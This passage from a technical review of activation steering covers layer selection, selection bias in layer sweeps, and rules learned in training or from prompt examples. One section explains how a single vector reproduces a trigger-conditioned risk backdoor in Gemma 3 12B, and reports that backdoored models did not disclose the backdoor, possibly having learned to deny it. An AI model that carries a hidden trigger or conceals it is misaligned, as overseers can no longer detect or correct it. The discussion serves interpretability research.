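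Steering in late layers can still work. A vector added at the last layer changes the token scores directly, and Galeone and colleagues reduced made-up answers by steering in the last six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Steering late is a bigger problem for a rule such as "give the opposite" than for a bias towards cheerful words, because the rule needs later layers to work out each answer.

### The layer that reads best may not steer best

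One shortcut for choosing a layer is to steer where a probe detects the rule most accurately. Wang and colleagues tested this in three models. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) made a similar comparison in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but steered blocks of five layers. They studied three behaviours, including awareness that a situation is high-stakes. In the table, depth runs from 0% at the first layer to 100% at the last.

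| Study | Model and target | Reads best | Steers best | Steering depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion | 27 | 20 | 74% |
| Wang and colleagues | Phi-4-Multimodal, emotion | 25 | 15 | 48% |
| Wang and colleagues | MiniCPM-o 4.5, emotion | 10 | 19 | 54% |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama 3.1, deception | 12 | 11–15 | 35–48% |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama 3.1, high stakes | 20 | 6–10 | 19–32% |
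| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama 3.1, sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 | 19–32% |

The best layer for steering usually comes before the best layer for reading, but in MiniCPM-o it comes nine layers after. In the most convincing single result, steering Qwen2.5-Omni towards joy at layer 27, where the probe was most accurate, raised the classifier's joy score by 0.02, the same as a random direction did.

The 26-fold gap that Wang and colleagues describe is between steering at four layers at once, which raised the score by 0.55, and steering at layer 27. Steering at layer 18 alone raised the score by 0.15, about seven times as much as layer 27, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.31. Neither ratio means much, because the effect at layer 27 is indistinguishable from zero.

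Comparing only the peak layers also overstates how much reading and steering disagree. Across layers, probe accuracy and steering effect correlated at 0.36 to 0.55 in the three models, so steering tended to work better at layers where probes were more accurate. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to count either a correlation below 0.30 or a gap of at least five layers between the peaks as a dissociation, and only the gap met its threshold. For Qwen2.5-Omni, they also used an unusual measure of reading, training probes on audio or images and testing them on text. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception data, the probe was almost perfect from layer 11 to layer 20, so calling layer 12 the best is nearly arbitrary.

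A probe is therefore more useful for narrowing the range of layers than for picking one. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steers at layer 40, in the middle of a range where its probe was about equally accurate, so that half the network can still process the added direction.

Wang and colleagues express a similar trade-off as a formula:

effect at layer L ∝ max(0, probe accuracy at L − θ) × max(0, layers remaining after L − τ)

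The thresholds θ and τ set how readable the concept must be and how many layers must remain. The formula was fitted separately to each model. It predicted the steering peak correctly at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-Omni and was one layer off in Phi-4, where it predicted layer 16. In MiniCPM-o it predicted layer 10, nine layers too early. Since the formula has two adjustable numbers for each peak, the two successes are weak evidence.

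They also recommend steering at 50–75% of a model's depth, since the best layer fell between 48% and 74% in all three models. But three layers picked at random would be that close together about 17% of the time. Steering towards joy at four layers of MiniCPM-o had no clear effect, so that model's peak may be partly noise. Bajwa and Poesio's blocks at layers 6–10 lie well outside the 48–74% range, which suggests there is no standard depth to rely on.

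### Predicting good layers from the training activations

Steered runs take a lot of work because the model has to generate text, which a person or a program must then score. The training activations already exist at every layer, so several studies try to use them to predict which layers are worth testing.

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, use the agreement between individual differences. If dᵢ is the difference between the activations with and without the behaviour for prompt i, the alignment of a layer is

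A = average of cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) over all pairs i ≠ j

A is near 1 when every prompt gives almost the same direction and near 0 when the directions have little in common. Braun found steering more reliable when the directions were similar.

They tested 20 concepts, such as apathy and describing everything in terms of cooking, in three models. An automated search tried up to 50 combinations of layer and strength, using earlier results to choose the next one. Restricting the search to the 15 layers with the highest alignment cut the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2. The final score hardly changed on average, but in 8 of the 60 pairs of model and concept it was noticeably worse, by up to 10.8 points out of 100. They ranked the layers by alignment at the end of the prompt but computed the vectors from the responses. Most of the failures occurred where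 alignment at the end of the prompt had little relation to alignment in the responses, which a researcher can check before steering.

Hundia and colleagues instead rank layers by how well the two groups separate along the steering direction:

d′ = |m₁ − m₀| / √((s₁² + s₀²)/2)

Here m₁ and m₀ are the means of the two groups' coordinates along the direction, and s₁² and s₀² are the variances of those coordinates. For example, if the means are +1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.65, d′ is about 3.1. Testing only the layer with the highest d′ takes 5 runs instead of 110, and testing the top three takes 15. The table shows how much of the full sweep's improvement each option kept, as a median over models and behaviours.

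| Task and source of the vector | Highest d′ only | Best of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Two-option questions, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free-form answers, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Free-form answers, end of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Free-form answers, last response token | 33% | 90% |

Some individual results were much worse than these medians. On two-option questions about hallucination in Gemma 2 9B, the best of the top three layers scored 76%, compared with 96% for the best layer in the full sweep. For free-form hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B, using vectors from the end of the prompt, the layer with the highest d′ scored 0.44, while the best layer scored 0.97. The sweep covered only layers 10–31, so it didn't test whether d′ would avoid a bad choice among the first ten. Small gaps mean little because each test set has only 50 questions or 32 prompts.

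In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) find that separation can be a poor guide to which layer to steer. Their measure divides the variance between the two groups by the total variance. For groups of equal size and the same activations, this equals d′²/(d′² + 4), so it would rank layers in the same order as d′. They tested it on yes/no questions about six personality traits. Without steering, Qwen2.5 3B assigned an average probability of 64.3% to the answer that matched the trait. Steering lowered this to 63.9% at a random layer and to 61.1% at the layer with the best separation. In the other four models, steering at the layer with the best separation worked about as well as steering at a random layer, or slightly better.

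They propose a score that measures how far the individual differences spread out, using the total length of the shortest tree of lines that connects them, where higher is better. This is nearly the opposite of Robertson and colleagues' advice, especially in a variant that uses only the directions of the differences. In Qwen2.5 3B, that variant raised the probability to 71.8% with one steered layer. For conscientiousness, it selected the model's last three layers, 33–35, and steering there reached 84.9%, compared with 51.6% at layers 21–23, which had the best separation.

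The conflict may arise partly because Nguyen and colleagues used the same steering multiplier at every layer, whereas Hundia and colleagues tuned it for each layer. The success of the last three layers is also less surprising on yes/no questions than it would be for a rule that needs a new answer for every input. Suppose a model's score for "yes" over "no" is +3 when "yes" is right and +1 when "no" is right. It always answers "yes" and gets half the questions right. Subtracting 2 from every score makes all the answers correct, but this only removes a bias towards "yes", because the scores already differed between the two kinds of question. The published results don't show whether this happened, but separate scores for questions where "yes" is right and questions where "no" is right would.

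Actual steering tests still have an advantage over these shortcuts. Nguyen and colleagues compared their main score with a method that tests candidate layers on labelled prompts and then chooses layers for each input. That method averaged 81.3% across the five models and took 15.9 minutes, while their score averaged 78.9% and took 8.4 minutes. Since a sweep takes so little time, there isn't much reason to skip it.

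### One layer or a block

Bajwa and Poesio steer a block because they found that the effect was spread over neighbouring layers. To choose it, they added each layer's own direction to a transcript without the behaviour, at a strength that moved the average activation of one group onto that of the other. They then asked the model whether the behaviour was present and recorded the probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Their measure is

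effect = (steered − without) / (with − without)

where "with" and "without" are the average values for transcripts that do and don't show the behaviour. An effect of 0 means that steering changed nothing, and 1 means that it closed the whole gap. They added up this effect over every run of five consecutive layers and kept the run with the highest total, using only training transcripts.

Steering several layers also increases the total push. If the vector added at layer 6 is still present at layer 10, five pushes of one gap each can add up to nearly five gaps. Wang and colleagues used the same relative strength at each of their four layers as in the single-layer test, so the rise from 0.15 to 0.55 may come from a stronger total push rather than from spreading it across layers. A fair comparison would also try stronger pushes at one layer.

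Using more layers can also make steering worse. With an existing score that combines separation and alignment, Nguyen and colleagues got 73.8% from one layer of a small Llama model, 81.4% from two and 75.1% from three. Wang and colleagues tested 12 pairs of layers. Eight pairs increased joy by more than the sum of their layers' separate effects, but six had less effect on sadness than the best single layer for sadness.

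The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of layers. Bajwa and Poesio selected their blocks by the model's judgement of a transcript, then checked whether steering changed what the model wrote. On new conversations about high-stakes situations, their strongest push had an effect of 1.34 on the model's judgement, more than the full gap, but the behaviour in its responses rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a ten-point scale. On maths questions, one push for sycophancy moved the judgement in the wrong direction, yet it raised sycophancy in the responses from about 1 to 9.4 and made them much less coherent. A sweep based on the responses might have chosen different layers.

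A single layer is easier to compare with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) later, because a five-layer block gives five directions to look for in five SAEs. Even with a single layer, there may be no SAE at the right layer. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses an SAE trained at layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B but steers at layer 33, where the results were better. The paper acknowledges that choosing a layer after seeing favourable results could introduce bias.

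### How much the best layer gains by chance

Suppose steering does nothing useful at any of 32 layers, and the model gives the target answer 50% of the time wherever the researcher intervenes. With 50 test prompts, the standard error of each layer's score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.071

or about 7 percentage points. If the errors at different layers are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 32 scores will on average be 2.07 standard errors above the true rate. That is 2.07 × 7.1, or about 15 points, so the "best" layer will typically score 65% even though all the layers are equally good. Searching over strengths as well makes this worse. With 110 independent combinations, the expected gain from chance rises to about 18 points.

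In practice, the errors aren't independent, because all the layers are tested on the same prompts. An unusually easy set of prompts raises all the scores together without favouring any one layer. If the errors at any two layers have a correlation of ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5 the gain is about 10 points, and with 0.8 it is about 6.5. Neighbouring layers probably have especially similar errors, so the true figure depends on the model and the task.

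A held-out test removes this bias. The researcher picks the layer that scored 65% on the validation prompts and tests it once on 50 new prompts. Those prompts had no influence on the choice, so the expected score is the layer's true rate, which is 50% in this example. Ordinary sampling error remains, at about 7 percentage points with 50 prompts and 3.5 with 200. The bias returns if the researcher changes the layer after seeing the test score and tests again on the same prompts.

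If a study reports its best layer without a held-out test, it should also test random directions at the same layers as a control and report their best score. Comparing the highest of 32 layer scores with a single score from a random direction favours the estimated direction even when it has no real effect.

The same bias can enter when researchers compare methods. Nguyen and colleagues report that their score beat the existing one in 10 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in four. Their table shows that they counted whichever of their two variants did better in each comparison. The main variant alone won seven, tied one and lost seven.

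### What a null sweep shows

When no layer steers the rule, the sweep rules out large effects only for the directions, positions and strengths tested. If steering at a layer flips none of 50 answers, the true flip rate there is probably below 6%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. A different direction at the same layer could still work.

Robertson and colleagues argue that many apparent failures come from an inadequate search. Some of their concepts worked over a wide range of layers and strengths, while others worked only in a narrow region that a coarse sweep could easily miss. They also found that, for some concepts, different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions on the same question, but the direction changed from question to question. These concepts took longer to optimise and reached lower scores. The concepts they tested were mostly styles and personalities,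 so their argument may not extend to a rule that needs a different answer for each input.

Averaging over inputs can also hide an effect. If different inputs respond at different layers, every layer in a standard sweep may look weak. *Where to Steer* (2026) compares a fixed layer, chosen for the highest average effect, with a method that predicts the best layer for each input. A single-layer sweep can also miss a rule that the model encodes redundantly across several layers or directions.

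A null result is more informative if the same code can steer a behaviour that other researchers have already steered, since this checks the hooks, strengths and scoring. A harder test is to train the steering vector directly on the output. If the trained vector also fails on new inputs at every layer and across a wide range of strengths, a poor choice of contrast is unlikely to be the problem. The failure would be fairly strong evidence that no single fixed vector, added at one layer and the chosen token positions, controls the rule in that model.

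## Rules learned through training

For some rules, a layer sweep finds a single vector that has the same effect as fine-tuning when added to the model's activations, even though fine-tuning can change every weight. One of these rules applies only when a trigger appears in the prompt. For other rules, the vector favours one answer whatever the question.

### Fine-tuning that amounts to one vector

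In out-of-context reasoning, a fine-tuned model uses what it learned from its training data to answer questions unlike any in that data. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied four examples of this in Gemma 3 12B.

| Task | Training data | Test of out-of-context reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe choices | Two-option questions where the model must always pick the riskier option, or always the safer one | Does the model describe itself as risk-seeking or cautious? |
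| Risk backdoor | The same kind of choice, risky if a trigger is in the prompt and safe otherwise | Does the model report having a backdoor? |
| Locations | Distances and compass directions between real cities and one with a codename, such as "City 12345" | Can the model name the city and answer questions about it? |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a random six-letter name | Can the model describe the function in words and in code? |

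They fine-tuned the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of them. For a weight matrix W and an input x, the output changes from Wx to

Wx + cBAx

where A and B are the trained matrices and c is a constant. B had 64 columns, so the added vector could point in many different directions depending on x. They first adapted the MLPs in every layer, then a single MLP. The best single layer was layer 22 for risk, layer 15 for a codename that stood for Tokyo, and layer 2 for the function 3x + 2. On the last two, adapting one layer worked better than adapting all of them, probably because a smaller change is less likely to overfit.

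To see what the single-layer adapter had learned, Wang and colleagues recorded the vector it added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of the 780 pairs of vectors had an absolute cosine similarity close to 1, so the adapter added nearly the same direction whatever the text was about. They published this comparison for every task except the backdoor. "Constant vector" is a slightly stronger description than the measurement supports, because cosine similarity ignores length and taking its absolute value hides reversals of sign.

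As a more direct test, they replaced the adapter with one fixed vector. They first used an average of the adapter's outputs. On the function 3x + 2, this vector matched LoRA at early layers, but the results varied more and generalised less well. They then trained vectors from scratch with the model's weights frozen. On the three tasks without a backdoor, these vectors did at least as well as LoRA.

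The risk vector must change how later layers compare the two options, because a vector that merely favoured A or B couldn't score as highly as it did. *Interim Research Report*, which evidently describes an earlier stage of the same work, reports a dataset of 288 questions in which the riskier option was randomly A or B. Adapting any single layer from about 18 to 28 gave roughly 97% accuracy on held-out questions, and a vector trained at layer 22 did slightly better than the adapter there. That difference is negligible, since 97% of about 58 held-out questions means two errors.

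The vector acts even more clearly as a switch in the function task. The function 3x + 2 gives 14 for an input of 4 and 32 for an input of 10, so a vector that pushed the model towards one number couldn't be right for both. Wang and colleagues added the vector only on the tokens of the codename, at layer 2. This makes the codename work like a name for 3x + 2, and later layers do the multiplication and addition, which Gemma could already do. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the base model already represents the concept and uses it in many tasks, so training only needs to find a vector that activates it. None of the four tasks requires a skill that the base model lacks, so the results don't show that one vector can teach a new rule.

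The logit lens showed that the tokens closest to the vector that made the model cautious included "cautious", "lowering", and words for "reduce" in Chinese and other languages. For the Tokyo vector, it showed only unrelated fragments such as "URI" and "teger", and the results for the other tasks' vectors weren't readable either. A vector can therefore control behaviour even when the tokens closest to it have no clear relation to that behaviour.

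*Interim Research Report* also compares the model's choices with its descriptions of itself. The researchers scaled the risk vector and added it at each layer in turn. It affected both kinds of answer at roughly the same layers, which they took as evidence against a separate mechanism for self-awareness. One commenter objected that the vector could carry two separate tendencies in different amounts, and the researchers agreed that the result wasn't conclusive. Each set of questions also had only ten items.

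### A constant vector that produces a conditional rule

Wang and colleagues trained a single vector that made the model choose the risky option only when the trigger was present, although this backdoor task seems to need something more complicated. They added the vector to the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, and the model made the right choice on nearly 100% of new examples of the same type.

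Attention offers a possible explanation. Each token has a key and a value, both computed from its activation. The last token has a query, q, which determines how much it takes from each earlier token's value:

weight on token j = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

Here kⱼ is the key of token j and d is the length of the query. Leaving aside normalisation, adding a vector v to the last token's activation a changes the query to

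q = W_Q a + W_Q v

If W_Q v matches the trigger's key, adding v makes the last token attend more to the trigger in prompts that contain it. Prompts without the trigger have no matching key, so adding v affects them differently.

Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens and the last token initially gives each a weight of 5%. Adding v raises the trigger's score by 5, which increases its weight to about 89%. Suppose v directly lowers the risky option's score by 2, while the trigger's value raises that score by 6 times the trigger's weight. With the trigger, the steered score is 6 × 0.89 − 2 = 3.3, so the model chooses the risky option. Without the trigger, the score is −2, so the model chooses the safe option.

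Wang and colleagues have some evidence for this account. When they ran the steered model but replaced the last token's queries at every layer with those from the unsteered model, the trigger stopped working. This shows that the effect depends on what the last token attends to, but the replacement could also have stopped the model from comparing the two options. Repeating the replacement with the vector that always produces risky choices would help separate these explanations. If that vector still worked, the steered model's queries would matter specifically for finding the trigger.

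The result also depended on how the model was trained to behave without the trigger. *Interim Research Report* first trained it to choose safely when the trigger was absent. Training it to keep its normal behaviour instead made accuracy on new examples much worse. One vector may therefore be enough to switch between two fixed policies, but not to leave the model's behaviour otherwise unchanged.

The model also failed the actual test of out-of-context reasoning, which was to report its backdoor. The original model claimed to have a backdoor more often than the models that had one. The researchers considered chance, the model's size and a bug in their code as explanations, and a second experiment convinced them that it wasn't a bug. A commenter suggested that, because admitting to a backdoor sounds unsafe, training a model to behave safely without the trigger might also train it to deny having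 one. LoRA failed the same test, so the failure isn't evidence that a vector can do less than LoRA.

Other vectors don't rely on queries in this way. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, steered refusal while holding every attention weight at its unsteered value. The steering effect fell by only 8.83% across three model families. A refusal vector therefore works mainly by changing the information that attention passes on, rather than by changing the attention weights.

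*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) gives another example of a fixed vector that changes how a model responds to part of its prompt. The researchers ran a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and the base model on prompts that contained no biasing cue, and averaged the difference in activations. Adding this average difference to the base model at layer 12 or 14 raised the rate at which it gave in to cues from 0.18 to 0.87 or 0.88. A random direction left the rate at 0.17–0.18. Since the vector came from prompts without cues, it can't have encoded any particular cue. It seems to make the model more responsive to whatever cue is present. The researchers measured these rates on 120 items they hadn't used to compute the vector, although 45 of them shared a cue-free prompt with an item they had used.

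A direction can also represent the trigger itself. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) covers image models in which a pattern in the picture makes the model output a chosen label. In each model, one direction controlled this backdoor, and adding it could activate the backdoor without the pattern. When the trigger looked different in every image, a fixed vector worked less well in early layers, which hadn't yet combined information from different parts of the image. With Gemma's risk vector, by contrast, the trigger still has to be in the prompt.

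### Narrow training leaves a constant trace

A constant vector may be a side effect of training on narrow data. If every training example concerns risk, the model can reduce its loss by leaning towards risk on all text, and nothing in the data penalises this.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for specific quirks. Some had learned false facts about baking, others gave dangerous financial advice, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts, then averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. Adding this average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made its answers resemble its training data. For example,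 the model with the cat preference wrote about cat coffee when asked for a joke about a barista.

They then gave this information to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. With five questions to each model, GPT-5 identified at least the general subject for 30 of the 33. Without the activation differences, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. It recovered details less often, scoring at least 4 out of 5 on 30% of models with the activation differences. For a false-fact model, just naming the topic earned a 2. The average difference is therefore much better evidence of what the training was about than of the rule the model learned.

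To test whether the trace affected behaviour, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's coordinate along this direction with the original model's coordinate on the same text. This made three models fine-tuned on false facts worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. It also improved predictions on ordinary text for Qwen and Llama, as one would expect if the direction reflected overfitting, but the result for Gemma was unclear. As control directions, they used differences between activations at random positions in chat data, which is a stricter comparison than random vectors.

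Mixing in one unrelated document for every ten training documents weakened the trace substantially. With two unrelated documents for every training document, steering was close to the untreated baseline. But the mixing also made a small Llama model learn the false facts less well, so a weaker trace sometimes reflected weaker learning. General chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace.

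Repeating Wang and colleagues' experiments with unrelated data mixed in would show whether one vector can still represent the rule. Until then, their result applies mainly to narrow fine-tuning. It gives less reason to expect one direction for a rule that a model learned alongside many others.

### Inferring a drug's class from its name

Models also learn rules during pretraining. Official drug names often have an ending that indicates their class, so a medically trained reader would guess that anything ending in "-cillin" is an antibiotic. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave language models invented names such as "dimicillin", and the models often treated them as real drugs of the matching class. On multiple-choice questions, OLMo 3 7B Instruct also relied mainly on the ending for 120 of 653 real drugs.

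Each question offered the definition that fitted the ending, two unrelated definitions and "non-existent drug", in random order. Mo and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for one direction that controlled whether the model accepted a name, by choosing the definition that fitted its ending, or rejected it as non-existent. They paired invented names that shared an ending, one the model had accepted and one it had rejected, and searched for a coordinate at the last token of the name that would swap the two decisions.

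Repeating the search at all 32 layers showed that the effect rose sharply from layer 2, peaked at layers 7–10 and disappeared after layer 17. At the peak, swapping the coordinate moved the probabilities about 85% of the way towards the other name's probabilities, as measured by KL divergence, and changed the model's top answer in 45% of cases.

Adding the direction had a larger effect. Mo and colleagues averaged the layer-8 directions from four training runs and tested the averaged direction on 150 held-out names, divided into three groups by the model's original response. At the strongest setting, pushing one way along it made the model reject 84% of the names it had confidently accepted, and pushing the other way made it accept 76% of the names it had confidently rejected. Random directions had almost no effect.

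The 45% flip rate from swapping is a better guide to how much this coordinate matters in ordinary use than the 84% and 76% from addition. A swap uses a value that the model produced for another name, whereas a strong addition can push the coordinate well beyond its normal range. The addition rates show how much the coordinate can affect the answer.

Steering success depended heavily on how the direction was found. At layer 8, the DAS direction flipped 76% of answers, while a difference-in-means vector built from the same kinds of pairs flipped 30%. Testing only the difference-in-means vector would have made this rule look much harder to control.

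The DAS direction from layer 23 had almost no effect, but this doesn't rule out a useful direction in the late layers. Mo and colleagues also copied activations between prompts and found that information about the ending is on the drug's name in roughly layers 2–10 and later moves to the end of the prompt. By layer 23, the model has already read this information from the name, but a late direction might still work at the last token of the prompt.

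The direction may also represent only part of the rule. It controls whether the model accepts an invented drug, but a different mechanism may match "-cillin" to antibiotics. A direction for "this drug exists" would produce the same flips, because once the model rejects the "non-existent" option, the ending identifies the best remaining answer. Steering names with meaningless endings would help distinguish these possibilities. If the model accepted those names as drugs too, the direction would represent existence in general. It would also be useful to test endings absent from the DAS training data, since Mo and colleagues split the data by the first part of the name, not by the ending.

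### Logical rules and a bias towards one label

A vector can appear to repair a logical rule when it only changes which label the model prefers. Yuan and Vlachos (2026) tested this with short arguments in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*. Given "Alice is a friend of Bob", the correct label for "Bob is a friend of Alice" is "entailment". Given "Alice is married to Bob", the correct label for "Alice is married to Alice" is "contradiction". Llama 3.2 1B Instruct labeled the entailments almost perfectly but mislabeled all 4,957 contradictions.

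Researchers computed a steering vector from the average difference in activations between questions the model had answered correctly and incorrectly, and added it at layer 13 of 16. When they applied it only to the contradiction questions, accuracy reached 100%. When they applied it to 500 entailment questions, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" to 298 of them. They call this check cross-rule transfer, because it tests the vector on related rules that the model already knows and that use the same labels.

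Two further results suggest that the vector changed the label rather than the reasoning. Adding it only at the final answer token had the full effect, while adding it only during the preceding reasoning had none. Raising one label's score by a constant also gave the same accuracy as the vector in every comparison. This is unsurprising at such a late layer. Steering at layer 2 raised overall accuracy from 63.4% to 78.9%, but made 3,465 correct answers wrong. A vector in the middle layers would have been a better test of whether the rule itself can be steered.

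The paper's inconsistencies make its exact numbers hard to rely on. Yuan and Vlachos write that no steering strength fixes the contradictions without harming the entailments. But their table for the vector applied to every question shows 100% accuracy at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and a drop only at 1.5. It is also unclear why the vector produces more "contradiction" answers. The model's correct answers were on entailment questions and its errors on contradictions, so correct minus incorrect should point towards entailment.

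Even if the table is right, perfect accuracy wouldn't prove that the vector repaired the rule. As with Nguyen and colleagues' yes/no questions, a moderate shift could correct every answer only by removing a bias towards one label. That would still count as a genuine repair under Yuan and Vlachos's criterion, because accuracy on the known rules stays above 95%. Cross-rule transfer therefore exposes harmful label bias well, but passing that test isn't enough. A useful second check is to compare the vector with a constant added to one label's score.

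### Counting brackets

The rule is easier to define exactly in small models trained on artificial languages. In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on strings of brackets. In the simplest language, every opening bracket needs a later closing one. Harder versions interleave up to eight types of bracket, each with its own count. After each token, the model had to list every bracket that could come next. An opening bracket is always allowed, but a closing bracket is allowed only if one of that type is still open. The number of open brackets is called the stack depth.

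Singh trained a linear probe to read each stack's depth from the model's 64-dimensional final activations. A probe with several classes has several weight vectors, so Singh took the single direction that accounted for most of their variation. Ablating it reduced the share of completely correct strings to almost zero, while ablating random directions had no effect.

The fall looks larger than it is because one mistake makes the whole string count as wrong. If the model were right at 90% of positions and its errors were independent, it would get only about 4% of 30-token strings completely right. Accuracy per position fell much less.

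A larger limitation is that Singh sent the ablated activations only to the linear output head. The experiment shows that the output head depends on this direction, but it can't show that the transformer uses the direction to keep count, because the counting is finished by then. It also doesn't support Singh's claim that the model has no backup representation of depth, because there was no later layer that could have used one. Singh proposes editing activations in the middle of the network as a next step.

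The experiment also tests only whether the direction is necessary. A stronger test would change the depth from one to zero and check whether the model stops allowing a closing bracket of that type while the other types remain unaffected.

### Different directions can have the same effect

Even when one direction is enough to control a rule, other directions may work too. In the risk experiments, a trained vector and the average LoRA vector both made the model cautious, although their cosine was only about 0.5, which is still far higher than two random directions would have. On the function task, Wang and colleagues trained the vector five times from different random starting points, and the results had low cosines with each other. They also had low cosines with the obvious candidate, the activation for the real function's name minus the activation for the codename. That difference worked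 well in early layers too.

One explanation is that later layers ignore most of what each vector adds. Suppose two vectors are

v₁ = u + n₁

v₂ = u + n₂

where u has length 1, n₁ and n₂ have length 2, and all three are at right angles. The cosine between v₁ and v₂ is 1/5, or 0.2. If later layers respond only to u, both vectors have exactly the same effect. This fits Shafran and Geva's finding that later layers are sensitive to relatively few directions.

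Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in refusal. They compared a difference-in-means vector with vectors from two training methods, all at the same layer, and the cosine similarities were only 0.10–0.42. For each vector, they identified the connections between model components that carried its effect. About a tenth of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect. These sets overlapped by about 90%, and the set for one vector also worked for the others. Random sets twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect. Setting 85–96% of each vector's entries to zero also preserved most of its effect, and some of the entries that mattered were the same across methods.

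Directions for different kinds of refusal can also produce similar behaviour. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 directions from prompts that a model might decline for different reasons, such as being harmful or missing information. Cosines between the directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Adding any of them made the model refuse more often, and they differed mainly in how the model refused. The direction from incomplete requests led to brief expressions of confusion, while the one from questions that treat the model as a person led to reminders that it isn't human.

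Some of this similarity comes from steering very strongly. When steered strongly along the direction from questions that treat it as a person, Gemma 2 9B refused every harmful prompt but also 97% of harmless ones. Any two directions that make a model refuse almost everything will look alike. Joad and colleagues found clearer differences at lower strengths, where most of the directions unrelated to safety took effect more gradually. The experiment therefore shows that many directions can produce refusals, but not that they all control the rule for when to refuse.

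A sparse autoencoder latent could have low cosine similarity with a steering vector and still steer the rule just as well, so comparing latents with a single steering vector is a poor way to find a rule inside a model.

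## Rules inferred from examples in the prompt

Examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, so whatever the model infers about the rule must be in its activations. Copying the right activations into another prompt should therefore make the model apply the rule there. Two groups tested this independently. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, summed the outputs of a few attention heads to make a "function vector". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, copied a whole activation, which they call a "task vector". Both kinds of vector made models apply a rule to new words in prompts without examples.

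### Copying a task vector

1. Write a prompt with examples of the rule, followed by a dummy query: "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. Run the model and copy the activation on the last arrow at layer L.
3. Write a second prompt that contains only the real query, "Corn →".
4. Run the model on it, replace the activation on the arrow at layer L with the copy, and let the remaining layers finish. If the rule came along, the answer is "Yellow".

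The copy can't contain the answer for corn, because the first prompt never mentioned corn. The replacement also erases any information about corn stored at the arrow up to layer L. Later layers therefore have to read "Corn" again and work out its colour, so the vector only switches on the rule.

Hendel and colleagues tested 18 rules in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The rules included translations, word forms, facts and operations on letters, all with one-token answers. With the layer L chosen on separate data, models given the vector instead of examples reached about 80–90% of their accuracy with examples. With neither the vector nor examples, they reached only 10–20% of that accuracy.

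They also left examples of one rule in the prompt and inserted the vector for another. When the examples showed picking the last item in a list and the vector was for picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time. This is good evidence that the vector carries a rule, because both rules choose from the same list, and a vector that merely favoured certain words couldn't make the model follow one rule rather than the other.

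However, replacing an activation changes all of its coordinates, so the experiment shows that the activation of one token at one layer can carry the rule, but not that a single direction in that activation can.

### Summing attention heads into a function vector

Todd and colleagues first tried a simpler method, averaging the last-token activation over many antonym prompts and adding the average at layer 12 of GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers. Given a new word and no examples, the model then produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time.

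To improve on this, they searched for the attention heads that carry the rule. Each layer's attention has several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds its own output to the residual stream. GPT-J has 16 heads per layer.

1. Run the model on prompts with ten correct examples each, and average each head's output at the last token. Call the average for head h and rule t āₕ,ₜ.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrate a rule.
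3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure the effect on the correct answer y:

   effect of h = P(y with head h replaced) − P(y without replacement)

4. Average each head's effect over prompts and rules, and keep the heads with the largest effects. Todd and colleagues kept 10 in GPT-J and 100 in Llama 2 70B.
5. Add up the averages from step 1 for the selected heads:

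   vₜ = Σ āₕ,ₜ

The same heads are used for every rule, but their average outputs differ between rules. Todd and colleagues added the vector to the last token's activation about a third of the way through the model, at layer 9 in GPT-J.

They report average accuracy on six rules: antonyms, capital letters, capital cities, French translations, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
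|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

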